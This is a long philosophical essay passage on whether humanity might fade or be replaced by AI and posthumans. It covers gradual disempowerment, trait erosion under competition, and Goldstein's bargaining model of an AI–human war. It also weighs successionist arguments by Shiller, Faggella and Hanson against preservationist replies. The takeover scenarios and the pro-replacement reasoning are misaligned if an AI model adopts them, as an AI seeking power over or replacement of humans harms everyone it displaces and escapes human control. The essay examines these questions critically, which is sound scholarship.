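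He in turn accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Williams doesn't believe the denial, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that it matches what Amodei has said publicly for years. Mowshowitz also calls the Axios framing uncharitable, because anyone who uses an AI agent already lets it make some decisions. The remarks about life-critical cases fit either reading. Letting an AI decide how to brake a car is very different from letting it decide how a country spends its money, and Amodei can consistently support the first and oppose the second.

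Many tasks together can amount to governing, even though the distinction between tasks and government is sound. Suppose the law requires a finance minister to sign every budget. If an AI drafts the budget, forecasts its effects and writes the minister's briefing, and nobody in the ministry can check the work, the AI has completed only three tasks, but the minister governs only on paper. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Executives at any company could oppose a handover in principle without preventing this.

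Amodei says it may make sense to slow or stop automation that threatens severe job losses, and that people should supervise AI that helps build its successors. Mowshowitz thinks none of the AI companies has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. The only better alternative he knows of to handing it control is not building it.

### Decline in distinctive traits

People could also keep their numbers and influence but stop being much like present humans. Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) considers how this might happen. Music, jokes, games and friendship take time and energy, and we enjoy them partly because they helped our ancestors attract mates and allies. Bostrom points out that they might not stay useful. If people could copy their minds, the minds that left the most copies might be those that put no effort into pleasure. He imagines a world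 of "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", in which workers spend their lives on tiny improvements to some measure of economic output.

He also imagines that competition might remove consciousness. People might hire a program to do their arithmetic, another to find the right words and eventually another to make their personal decisions. If those programs had no experiences, a person who replaced every part of their thinking would end up with none, although their business might be doing better. This depends on whether unconscious programs can do the same work more cheaply. Nobody knows whether certain kinds of thinking always produce experience. If they do, competition can't remove the experience without also removing the thinking.

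How fast such traits would disappear depends on how fast minds reproduce. Suppose one mind in a million doesn't care for music and, because this saves time, leaves 5% more copies than the others in each round of reproduction. Such minds would make up half the population after about 283 rounds. That would take humans more than 8,000 years, but it would take uploaded minds that copied themselves once a month less than 24 years. The numbers are invented, but they show why a slight disadvantage that people today could ignore might matter a great deal to minds that can be copied.

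Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* compares the danger to an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied fastest became the most common. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to about 220, because it no longer needed the parts that had helped the virus survive elsewhere. Sotala thinks technology could make much of human nature unnecessary in the same way. For example, people who could edit their desires might make themselves permanently satisfied and then do almost nothing else.

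The stripped-down strand could survive only because Spiegelman supplied what it could no longer get for itself. A complicated economy might still reward curiosity, trust and humour, since people who work together need to understand one another. So the experiment shows that competition can remove complex traits once they stop being useful, but not which human traits will stop being useful. Bostrom suggests that a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, could protect traits that people value by restraining competition, though Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

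In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes a milder outcome. An "em" is a computer emulation of a human brain. Employers can copy the best workers as often as they like, so wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em. Most ems are copies of a few very productive people, and many exist only long enough to finish a job. Ordinary humans can't keep up with the ems' speed and live mainly on investments.

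Selection is as severe in Hanson's world as in Bostrom's, but Hanson expects ems to still fall in love, gossip and take pride in their work. He assumes that engineers can copy a brain without understanding it well enough to redesign it, so employers can choose whom to copy but can't remove much from the copies. If engineers learned to edit minds freely, Hanson's world could become Bostrom's. Even without editing, a population copied from a few hundred workaholics would lack most of the variety found among people today, though each member would have a human mind.

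### Whether fading is better than sudden replacement

A machine takeover that killed everyone in a week would cut short billions of lives. The best reason to prefer fading is that it could avoid this entirely. But a slow decline can cause great suffering. If food and energy became slightly less affordable every year, several generations might live in growing poverty, and the total suffering could exceed that of a quick and painless end. Old people in a shrinking population might also be poorly cared for, with few younger people to look after them, unless machines did it well.

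People who agree to each step toward humanity's fading haven't necessarily agreed to the outcome, though fading through their own choices seems more respectful of their wishes than a catastrophe. A couple who decide to have one child don't consent to a world of 280 million people, and a manager who lets an AI choose suppliers doesn't consent to an economy that nobody understands. Competition can also leave people without a real choice, as when a firm has to automate or close. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come into even a benevolent handover. A referendum could supply some of it, but it would also bind people not yet born, who would find it hard to take back the power already given away.

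Slow changes are often easier to reverse, though this varies a lot between the three kinds of decline. If a population of 280 million began having three children per woman, it would return to eight billion in about ten generations. Lost influence is harder to regain, because people would need influence to get it back. A lost trait might be the hardest to recover. Someone who has edited out the desire for friendship wouldn't miss having friends and may see no reason to restore it. Slowness therefore helps only if people notice the decline while they can still stop it and still want to.

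Responsibility is easier to assign after a sudden takeover, because someone built or released the system that did it. When humanity fades gradually, millions of people each contribute a little, and each can truthfully say that stopping alone would have made no difference. But a company that foresees the decline, profits from it and lobbies against limits bears far more blame than a customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe. Gradual decline also gives more people a chance to object, so more of them share responsibility for letting it continue.

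A slow decline would be much better than a massacre if people understood it, chose it and could reverse it, but it might be only slightly better if it was forced on them or they noticed it too late.

### Whether coexistence could last

Humanity might stop fading while there were still people with good lives, if posthumans were willing to live alongside them. Torres expects posthumans to want the resources that ordinary humans use, and also thinks that advocates of an AI-run world haven't thought through the transition to it. Torres says that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want to hand power to AI, and it is doubtful that most would change their minds if they heard more about the promised utopia. If so, any handover would begin with most people opposed to it, which would make peaceful coexistence harder.

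*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, explains how fighting could break out even if it hurt both sides. It uses a bargaining model that political scientists apply to wars between states. Suppose AIs and humans are dividing resources worth 100. The AIs have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war would leave the AIs with 50 and the humans with 30, so both sides would do better with any agreement that gave the AIs between 50 and 70.

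But suppose both sides expect the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 90% next year. The AIs could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less, leaving the humans with at most 20. Humans who foresaw this might fight now for an expected 30. The AIs could promise not to use their future strength, but nothing would make them keep the promise. Goldstein thinks such commitment problems are especially likely between AIs and humans. He also thinks the two sides are especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and people can't easily tell what is happening inside AI systems.

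Property might keep people secure. If the economy grew to a thousand times its present size and humans owned 1% of it, their total income would be ten times what the whole world earns now. But land doesn't grow with the economy. If AIs wanted land as much as people did, owners of 1% of the wealth could afford about 1% of the land. For eight billion people, that is about 190 square metres each, less than a tennis court. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of their families stayed comfortable for generations, so property may protect people's comfort for longer than it protects their control.

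Property is worth something only if courts and police enforce it. Hanson argues that ems and AIs would need laws to deal with one another, and that robbing humans would weaken the laws that protected ems and AIs too. But societies have often protected most people's property while taking a weaker group's. American settlers, for example, enforced contracts among themselves while seizing Native land. Law would protect humans more if powerful AIs found it hard to take away humans' rights without weakening their own, for example because humans and AIs jointly owned most companies.

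Successors that cared about people for their own sake would be the best protection, because they wouldn't need any other reason to leave us alone. They might have to give up very little to be kind. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that collected all the rest could leave us our share and hardly notice. Successors that were completely indifferent to people wouldn't make even that small sacrifice, since they would gain a little by taking our share.

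Competition might wear away even sincere concern for people, as it does the love of music in the earlier example. But this also depends on how much that concern reduces copying. If leaving Earth its sunlight reduced the number of copies a mind could make by one part in two billion, minds that took the sunlight would need tens of billions of rounds of copying to grow from one in a million to half the population. By then, the Sun would probably have made Earth uninhabitable, unless the copying was extremely fast.

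## Arguments that human form need not be preserved

Some writers wouldn't mind humanity fading if something good took its place, and a few would welcome it. Their arguments can lead to the modest conclusion that it is permissible for people to give up human form, either by changing themselves or by letting a different kind of being come after them, or to the stronger conclusion that people ought to make way for something better.

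### Species, substrate and moral status

In 1970 the British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" for prejudice in favour of one's own species. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which focused on farm and laboratory animals. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to machines in "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" (2014), proposing that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon.

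The argument against favouring human form goes like this.

1. How much a being matters for its own sake depends on its capacities, such as whether it can suffer, enjoy things or make plans.
2. Neither species nor substrate is a capacity.
3. So a nonhuman with the same capacities as a human matters just as much.
4. To favour the human anyway is a prejudice, like favouring one race over another.

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same work, and she still feels pain and makes plans. Hurting her would be as wrong as before. Substrate could still matter indirectly. If only living tissue can feel, she would lose the capacity for pain along with her neurons, but the change of substrate would matter morally only because it caused that loss.

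Robin Hanson suspects that this kind of prejudice partly explains why people fear AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that some "recoil from the very idea of a metal mind", though he also blames a simpler fear of change. Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism and defended loyalty to one's own species.

Even if all four steps are right, they don't establish who should exist. A family that moves into a street has the same moral status as the people who already live there, but nobody infers that the neighbours should leave or stop having children, since equal status protects them too. Larry Page's charge of speciesism would be fair against someone who saw no harm in torturing a conscious machine, but not against someone who merely objects to a takeover, because people may resist conquest by their equals.

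A successionist could reply that if capacities determine moral status, a machine with a far richer mental life than ours might matter more than we do, much as most people think a person matters more than a mouse. But if status keeps rising with capacity, a brilliant woman with intense feelings matters more than her placid sister, and few opponents of speciesism would accept that. Those opponents could say instead that everyone above a certain level of capacity counts equally. People are presumably above that level, so no machine could outrank them.

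The reply also doesn't explain why anyone should build the superior machine. Until somebody does, it has no interests that we could neglect.

### Shiller's case for artificial replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a reason to build such beings. He assumes that engineers will be able to make minds that match ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that they could leave out ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy. He thinks humans have these faults because evolution favoured our ancestors' survival over their wellbeing.

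1. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.
2. Resources are limited, so the land and energy that sustain humans can't also sustain these beings.
3. We should make the lives of later generations much better whenever this would cost us relatively little, even if different beings will exist as a result.
4. So once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and devote its resources to them.

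Shiller concludes that we should "engineer the extinction of the human race", but he rules out force and suicide. He suggests that each generation could be smaller than the one before, and that the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and claims only that it would be the "good and decent" thing to do.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed a principle for medical ethics that parents should select the child likely to have the best life from among those they could have. Shiller builds on this principle and sees no reason to exclude artificial children from the selection.

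Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose the Earth supplies 1,000 units of resources to each generation.

| | Human world | Artificial world |
|---|---|---|
| Resources per life | 10 | 2 |
| Number of lives | 100 | 500 |
| Wellbeing per life | 50 | 80 |
| Total wellbeing | 5,000 | 40,000 |

On the total view of welfare, the best future is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so the artificial world is better by 35,000 in every generation. If each of the last hundred humans lost 5 through loneliness or worry, the total loss of 500 would occur only once, while the benefits, as Shiller points out, would continue for all the generations that followed.

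The total view also favours some replacements that Shiller doesn't defend. If each artificial life were worth only 12, five hundred of them would add up to 6,000, still more than 5,000. Derek Parfit called an extreme version of this result the Repugnant Conclusion. Shiller avoids it by considering only successors with better lives. He also doesn't commit to the total view, and someone who cared about average wellbeing would also prefer 80 to 50.

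On the total view, replacing humans with machines can be better even if the machines are probably not conscious. If the machines felt nothing, their world would be worth 0. But if we multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, replacement has the higher expected value as long as the chance that they are conscious is above 12.5%, because 12.5% of 40,000 is 5,000. Someone who reasoned this way might accept a risk of almost seven in eight that nobody would be left to experience anything.

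Other philosophers think that an act can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. On their view, replacement is slightly bad, because the only loss or gain that counts is that the hundred living humans lose 5 each, or 500 in total. The humans who would otherwise have been born never exist, so none of them misses out. The artificial beings enjoy their lives, but they wouldn't have been worse off if nobody had built them, because they wouldn't have existed.

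This view gives humanity little protection, though, because it provides no reason to continue the species for the sake of people not yet born, and a change in how living people feel could reverse the verdict. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after we die. If this added meaning were worth 8 to each living person, the loss of 5 would become a gain of 3. But people could have artificial offspring without giving up human ones, and this source of meaning would presumably weaken as the offspring became less human-like.

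Shiller's best defence is that some acts seem wrong even though they are bad for nobody in particular. Suppose present people could each gain 5 in welfare by polluting heavily, and that this would also change who meets whom and so which children are born. The people of the next century would have lives worth 20. Without the pollution, different people would have lived, with lives worth 50. The pollution isn't bad for the people who are born, because they wouldn't exist without it and their lives are worth living, but most of us still think it is wrong. If we may not choose 20 over 50 in order to gain 5, Shiller asks, why shouldn't we choose 80 over 50 if we each lose 5? He adds that most large policies have some bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything.

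We can accept what he says about pollution without accepting replacement. We might owe later generations decent lives, but not the best possible lives. The pollution would then be wrong if a life worth 20 isn't decent, and nobody would have to replace people whose lives are worth 50. Good effects could still make up for bad ones, because a benefit can justify a harm even when nobody is obliged to provide that benefit. For example, helping a stranger move house is a good excuse for missing lunch with a friend, even though nobody has to help.

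Shiller also considers objections that don't depend on who will exist. One is that imperfections give life depth. He replies that engineers could include whatever flaws make a life better, even gambling problems, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the right ones. Another is that we could improve humans instead. He expects building new beings to be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and says improved humans would still need a lot of food and space.

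Shiller's reply about diversity is less convincing. He says that artificial beings could be more varied than people, and that we could return the rest of the Earth to its natural state. But in a footnote he finds it about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life and use the resources for artificial beings. Anyone appalled by the footnote has a reason to doubt the principle behind both proposals. Shiller accepts that sceptics may take his argument as evidence that one of its assumptions is false.

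### Faggella's flame and torch

Dan Faggella thinks more than wellbeing is at stake. In his New York talk, as Vox paraphrases it, he compared consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. He told the audience they could "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions".

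1. What ultimately matters is the flame, not the torch.
2. It is better if the flame lasts longer, spreads further and takes richer forms.
3. A posthuman intelligence could carry it much better than humans can.
4. So we should be willing to let such an intelligence take over from us.

Faggella thinks "potentia", Latin for power, should expand. He borrows the term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who connected a thing's power with its ability to exist and to produce effects. Faggella uses it for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going, so a clam's shell and a human language would both be forms of potentia. In the notes to *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he predicts that AGI and the merger of humans with machines will "radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". His guest, the cosmologist Brian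 Thomas Swimme, sees humanity as one expression of a larger creative process, not as the centre of value.

Shapiro takes potentia to mean "the spark of life", which makes it sound much like the flame. But a program might copy itself across the galaxy and defeat every rival without feeling anything. If potentia were all that mattered, we would have to prefer that program to ourselves. Faggella avoids this conclusion by requiring a worthy successor to be conscious as well as powerful.

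Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that value is "always value to someone". If she is right, there is no cosmic standpoint from which humanity is worth less than its successor, and we are entitled to care about ourselves. But a conscious AI would be someone too, and its life could be valuable to it, so her objection gives us no reason to think that only human lives have value.

The philosopher Tom Regan made a related complaint about utilitarians, who he thought treated individuals like cups and valued only the liquid inside. A father doesn't love his daughter as a container of happiness, and he wouldn't exchange her for a happier girl. If a person dies and a machine starts up, one stream of experience ends and another begins. Calling this "passing on the flame" leaves out the death and wrongly implies that a single flame passes from one carrier to the next.

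Faggella could accept all this about people who are alive now. But nobody yet knows who will be alive in the year 3000, or loves any of them in particular. Regan's complaint is therefore a much stronger argument for protecting existing people than for the claim that future people must be human.

The torch image only weakly supports replacement, because one torch can light another and keep burning. Musk's "biological bootloader" is a harsher comparison, since a bootloader is no longer needed once the main system is running. To argue for replacing humanity and not just spreading the flame, Faggella would have to add that humans would hold their successor back or use resources it needs.

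His second premise is hard to accept if it means that we should maximise one quantity. Suppose we could measure the flame, and a data centre could run either one long and varied life worth 1,000 or a million copies, worth 0.01 each, of a program that relives the same pleasant second. The copies would total 10,000, so anyone maximising the flame would choose them, but most people would think that nearly everything worthwhile had been lost.

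Faggella can say that variety and depth also count, and he does hope for new kinds of moral value as well as more bliss. But then someone has to weigh variety against bliss, and for now only humans can do that, using the values they already have. Vox describes him as imagining "forms of moral value that we could never even dream of". Such values may well exist, but if we can't dream of them, we also can't check whether a particular machine has them, so the possibility gives us little reason to trust that machine with the future.

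### Hanson on strange descendants

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), Hanson relies less on unknown values than on the claim that the future was never going to belong to people just like us.

1. Human culture is very flexible, and over the past 100,000 years it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy.
2. Technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times as fast within a century or so.
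3. So our biological descendants will probably soon have values very different from ours.
4. We don't think this makes it right to prevent them from existing or to control them forever.
5. AIs would be our descendants too.
6. So AIs deserve similar regard, however strange they are.

If the world changed fifty times faster than it does now, a woman who lived to eighty would see as much change as 4,000 years would now bring. Hanson grants that AIs would come about "via metal and math, instead of via squishy bio-carbons, sex, and parenting", but doubts that this can matter so much.

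Many of Hanson's readers replied that human descendants would at least share more of our values. He complains that they couldn't explain why, but a shared inherited brain is a plausible explanation. The story of Gilgamesh, which is about 4,000 years old, tells of a king who can't bear the death of his friend. We share hardly any of his religion or politics but still understand his grief, probably because people's inherited brains stayed much the same while their cultures changed. An AI might have no such feelings in common with us.

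Hanson asks how sure we are that rapidly changing human descendants wouldn't kill the generations before them. The question is fair because shared biology has not stopped conquerors from massacring people. Our descendants might also edit their brains, while some AIs will have learned about grief from human writing. Human and artificial descendants therefore differ in degree, though the difference could still be large.

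Biological descent doesn't seem important enough to justify treating human descendants and AIs so differently. After ten generations, a descendant has on average about a thousandth of any one ancestor's genes. Parents who adopt a child usually love that child as much as they would have loved a biological one. Descent may matter more because it affects who gets a share in the future. People from every part of the world are having children, whereas a few companies are building the most capable AIs. Most people's only contribution to those AIs is writing that the companies used, often without asking.

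Gradual change matters mainly because it gives people time. Parents live alongside their children for decades, so they can pass on what they care about and object to what their children do. But Hanson expects human culture to stop changing gradually too. He considers a future in which a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates. Someone in that world might find their grandchildren more foreign than we would find a medieval monk. This is a reason to prefer slow change, whether the descendants are human or artificial.

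Consent matters much more when newcomers can take the lives or homes of people who are still there. Nobody asked medieval farmers whether they would accept us as their heirs, and we don't think we wronged them, because they were dead long before we arrived. A commenter on Hanson's post wrote that "all humans die" seemed an important difference between his ordinary future and the feared AI takeover. Hanson accepts that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect older people's property than a whole changing society would.

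He is nevertheless wary of letting people vote on such changes. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming, and that we owe some of our progress to their ignorance. He may be right, but no one is entitled to risk people's lives without asking them just because people have benefited from changes they would have rejected.

Hanson goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) and wants us to free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". That seems right for an AI that already exists and has interests, within the limits we set for people. But before an AI exists, there is nobody to free. Its designers will influence its values whether they mean to or not, and trying to make it kind no more enslaves it than raising a child to be kind enslaves the child.

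### Permissible or required

The four arguments require different premises for the modest conclusion than for the strong one.

| Argument | What the modest conclusion needs | What the strong conclusion also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status | Nonhumans can matter as much as humans | A duty to create such beings and make room for them |
| Shiller's | Artificial lives can be good, and people may choose to have no children | A duty to create the best lives possible, and too few resources for both kinds of being |
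| Flame and torch | Nonhuman minds can have experiences of value | A duty to spread as much value as possible, and humans who get in the way |
| Hanson's | Strangeness alone doesn't make a descendant bad | A duty to give up our place while we still want it |

The modest conclusion also requires that human form not be so valuable that giving it up would be wrong even if people wanted to. The people who change must agree to it, and they mustn't seriously harm others. A woman who uploads her mind may be deciding about her own life, but a company that builds a machine able to displace everyone is deciding for billions of other people. Similarly, a couple has the right to remain childless, but not to stop their neighbours from having children.

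Someone who rejects succession by AI may still need the strong premises. Torres says that many Silicon Valley futurists want posthumans to take over from our species, but only if they are "extensions of us". If these futurists think that people who don't want to change should also disappear, they have to explain why, as Shiller does.

Shiller thinks replacing humans would be good, but he allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave people free to have human children. To conclude that replacement is required, we would have to hold that the interests of beings who don't yet exist outweigh that right.

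The premise about resources may be the hardest to defend in the long run. Shiller imagines humans and artificial beings competing for the Earth, though he would allow a "token number" of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. Successors who could use the rest of the solar system could leave room for many more. Suppose they had a million units of resources instead of a thousand. If they used everything for themselves, their total wellbeing would be 40 million. If they left the original thousand units to the hundred humans, the total would fall by 35,000, less than a tenth of one percent. On a strict total view, they should still take those units, but anyone who gives even a little weight to the humans' wishes would leave them alone.

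## Arguments that human form should be preserved

Among people who want the future to stay human, some want to preserve the species, some a way of thinking and feeling, and some particular things that already exist. An argument that rules out one kind of successor may therefore allow another.

### Loyalty to the species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that people may favour humans simply for being human. He held that nothing is important or unimportant to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. There is therefore no cosmic scale on which humanity could rank low. People who favour humans mean only that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe.

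Peter Singer and other critics would replace the category "human" with capacities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why those capacities should count. If they count because we value them, then human beings should count too, because we also value them. If they count because the world is better for containing rational creatures, the argument again assumes a cosmic scale of value, which Williams rejected. People already treat "it's a human being" as a reason to act. When they hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without first asking how rational the person is.

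Williams left out a third possibility, that a capacity can matter to the creature that has it. A cow's pain is bad for the cow even if we don't care about it and it has no cosmic importance. That gives us a reason to care about cows, and Williams agreed that we should care about animals. It also gives us a reason to care about conscious machines, but it doesn't show that we must care about everyone equally.

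Utilitarians often appeal to an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that feeling all this suffering would be unendurable, and that anyone guided by it would destroy the planet if they could. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would feel everyone's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, doubts that this would be much comfort. But the impartial standard could still be right even if no sane person could bear to be the observer, just as a judge can weigh two claims fairly without feeling both parties' distress.

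Critics charge that Williams's reasoning would excuse racism, since a racist can also say "he's one of us". Williams replied that racists have rarely relied on race alone. When asked for a justification, they falsely claimed that Black people were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans, he argued, don't need such excuses. He added that animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or people of colour, he said, is already prejudiced.

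Savulescu answers that the first difference is accidental, since racists could drop their excuses and simply prefer their own race. Grau points out that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a fact about us can be fundamental even if it could have been otherwise. But Savulescu's imagined racist would be as wrong as a real one, so false excuses can't be the only thing wrong with racism.

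A better answer draws on what Williams wrote about group loyalty. He compared loyalty to the species with the Basques' loyalty to their culture, and admitted that such loyalties often come with lies and violence. Parents who speak Basque at home to keep the language alive wrong nobody, but a Basque employer who turns away equally good applicants because they aren't Basque wrongs them. Loyalty can justify keeping something going, but not denying others what they are owed. By this standard, people could justifiably refuse to build a machine that would displace them, but not torture a conscious one on the grounds that it wasn't human. Once machines can ask for reasons, what Williams said about animals won't apply to them. He thought that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem".

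### Benevolent aliens

Williams used such aliens to test people who reject any loyalty to the species. If the visitors want to eat us, the case is easy, and we fight back. But suppose they are kind, fair and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachment to one's own species causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our culture. In Williams's more extreme version, the aliens might study our history and decide that we can't be reformed, and that this part of the universe will never be better until they remove us.

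Someone who judges only by principles that all rational beings could share might have to agree with the aliens. If she hesitated, she couldn't rule out that her hesitation was another prejudice. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left.

Grau quotes Singer's reply: "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing humanity, but would accept the verdict if it were correct. Savulescu says we could resist out of self-interest even if morality were on the aliens' side. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether resistance could be morally right.

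Opposing the aliens could be justified even without loyalty to humanity. Killing innocent people who object violates their rights, whatever their species, so anyone who believes in such rights can oppose the aliens. The case is therefore a problem mainly for people who judge only by the total amount of good. But rights are much less helpful if the aliens harm nobody and just ask us, with good evidence, to stop having children, which is roughly what Shiller proposes. We could either refuse or agree without violating anyone's rights. Many people would want to refuse even if they believed the evidence, and loyalty to humanity would give them a reason.

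Taken literally, loyalty to a species is loyalty based on shared descent. Savulescu thinks species membership is too arbitrary to deserve it. He imagines that we discover half of all humans are made of silicon, and expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that we would still call them human, because the everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. On this reading, the loyalty Williams defends is to those who share our kind of life, so it protects familiar minds and values more than ancestry. An uploaded person who still had dinner with friends and worried about her mother might have a better claim to that loyalty than a distant biological descendant who no longer lived that way.

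### Values that depend on what we are

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar gave a different reason to stay human in *Humanity's End* (2010). He calls his view species-relativism.

1. Our values depend partly on the kind of being we are, including what we can feel and whom we can love.
2. Radical enhancement would turn us into a different kind of being, with different values.
3. So, judging by the values we have now, we lack a reason to want that being's experiences and abilities.

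Suppose a clinic could turn a woman into a creature that enjoyed ocean currents more than she enjoys anything now, but cared nothing for her husband and sons. On Agar's view, the fact that the creature would be glad of the change gives the woman no reason to undergo it.

The argument seems to prove too much, because people already expect their values to change. An eight-year-old who cares mostly about horses knows that she will have other interests at thirty, and she may still want to grow up. Agar could answer that the child can see what she will become, since she is surrounded by adults and loves some of them, whereas nobody has met a posthuman. This answer supports changing gradually and assessing the results of each step, rather than never changing.

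Hughes, one of four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in the book, disagreed with him for fifteen years. In October 2026 he decided that Agar had described a real danger but blamed the wrong beings for it. Agar feared that posthumans would come to see their interests as separate from ours, and thought that even kind ones would threaten our autonomy because we would live under a power we couldn't understand.

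Hughes thinks this fear is misplaced for gradual enhancement, partly because he considers the boundary of the human arbitrary. He also argues that enhanced people would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund, and would still have families and neighbours. Superintelligent machines, by contrast, are arriving all at once, built for profit and opaque even to their makers. He expects a cognitively enhanced elephant would fit into our society more easily than a typical machine mind, because machine minds could vary far more than those of mammals. Hughes therefore wants "a conservative immigration policy for machines", under which they could earn legal personhood but wouldn't start with it.

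Agar's argument gives no generation a reason to refuse gradual change, because each might approve of the next by its own values, even if the first would be horrified by the last. But this doesn't show that the changes would lead to a good outcome.

When Hughes uses the argument against machines, he relies more on the fear of domination than on species-relativism. Species-relativism concerns what we have reason to become, and we can build machines without becoming them. Domination by a dynasty of enhanced humans would be just as bad. The machines may also be less alien than he suggests, since today's models have learned many of our concepts from human writing. His case is strongest against a superintelligence that had learned little from us and that we couldn't remove from power.

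Species-relativism protects mental organisation and values, as does the argument in the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's 2022 essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel thinks being human has moral worth beyond happiness. He points out that drugs keep the citizens of *Brave New World* happy, but their society is still a dystopia because they have no human relationships. He also proposes a "Shakespeare Test", which a future civilisation passes if it can still appreciate Shakespeare's plays and recognise parts of itself in them. Conscious robots moved by *King Lear* could help a civilisation pass, whatever their bodies or ancestry.

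Hoel also argues that our ethics breaks down for beings very unlike us, since nobody can say what murder would mean for a mind that can copy itself without limit. This is a good reason not to rush into a future we can't evaluate. But if our ethics does break down, we also can't say that these beings' societies would be bad, as Hoel does when he calls such futures a "horror".

### Keeping what already exists

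The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended one form of conservatism in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that if a thing is valuable, we have a reason to keep that very thing, not just to create as much value as we can. He had used the same pencil eraser since he became a lecturer in the 1960s, and would have hated to swap it for another, even an identical one.

The eraser mattered only to Cohen, but something similar is true of things that matter to many people. Suppose a village church has a medieval wall painting, and a donor offers to pay a gifted artist to paint over it with a new one that every critic agrees would be slightly better. The parish would be right to refuse. If the parishioners wanted only the most beauty on that wall, they would have to accept, and accept again when a still better artist came along. Each painting would matter to them only as a temporary holder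 of beauty, like the cups in Tom Regan's complaint about utilitarians.

Cohen didn't think that existing value should always win, and he didn't want to conserve injustice. Whether a preference for existing value would protect the human world depends on how strong the preference is. In the earlier illustration of Shiller's argument, which used invented numbers, the human world was worth 5,000. With 25% extra weight for existing value, it counts as 6,250. That is more than the 6,000 for an artificial world of barely worthwhile lives, but far less than the 40,000 for the world of excellent lives. To reject that world too, we would have to give existing value more than eight times its normal weight.

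What this kind of conservatism protects depends on what we think exists. If Ghiselin and Hull are right that a species is a single historical thing, like France, then humanity is the sort of thing we can cherish and keep, and the argument protects our line of descent. It can also protect languages, friendships and landscapes. But it favours whatever already exists. If posthumans had already replaced us, a follower of Cohen would have a reason to keep them and none to bring us back. The argument also doesn't count against adding something new alongside what we have.

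### Projects that need future people

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. He expects that in either case many people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher whose cure is decades away, or someone planting an avenue of oaks, would have little reason to go on.

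Scheffler concludes that we depend far more than we realise on people who don't exist yet. Most people carry on with their work even though they know they will die, but they might not if they knew that nobody would come after them. So in some respects, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

Some critics think Scheffler exaggerates. Harry Frankfurt, in a reply printed in the same book, argued that many things would still be worth doing, such as making music or relieving pain. Susan Wolf suggested that people facing humanity's end could still find reasons to care for one another. These replies are plausible for activities whose benefits come soon, but not for long-term work such as the cancer researcher's.

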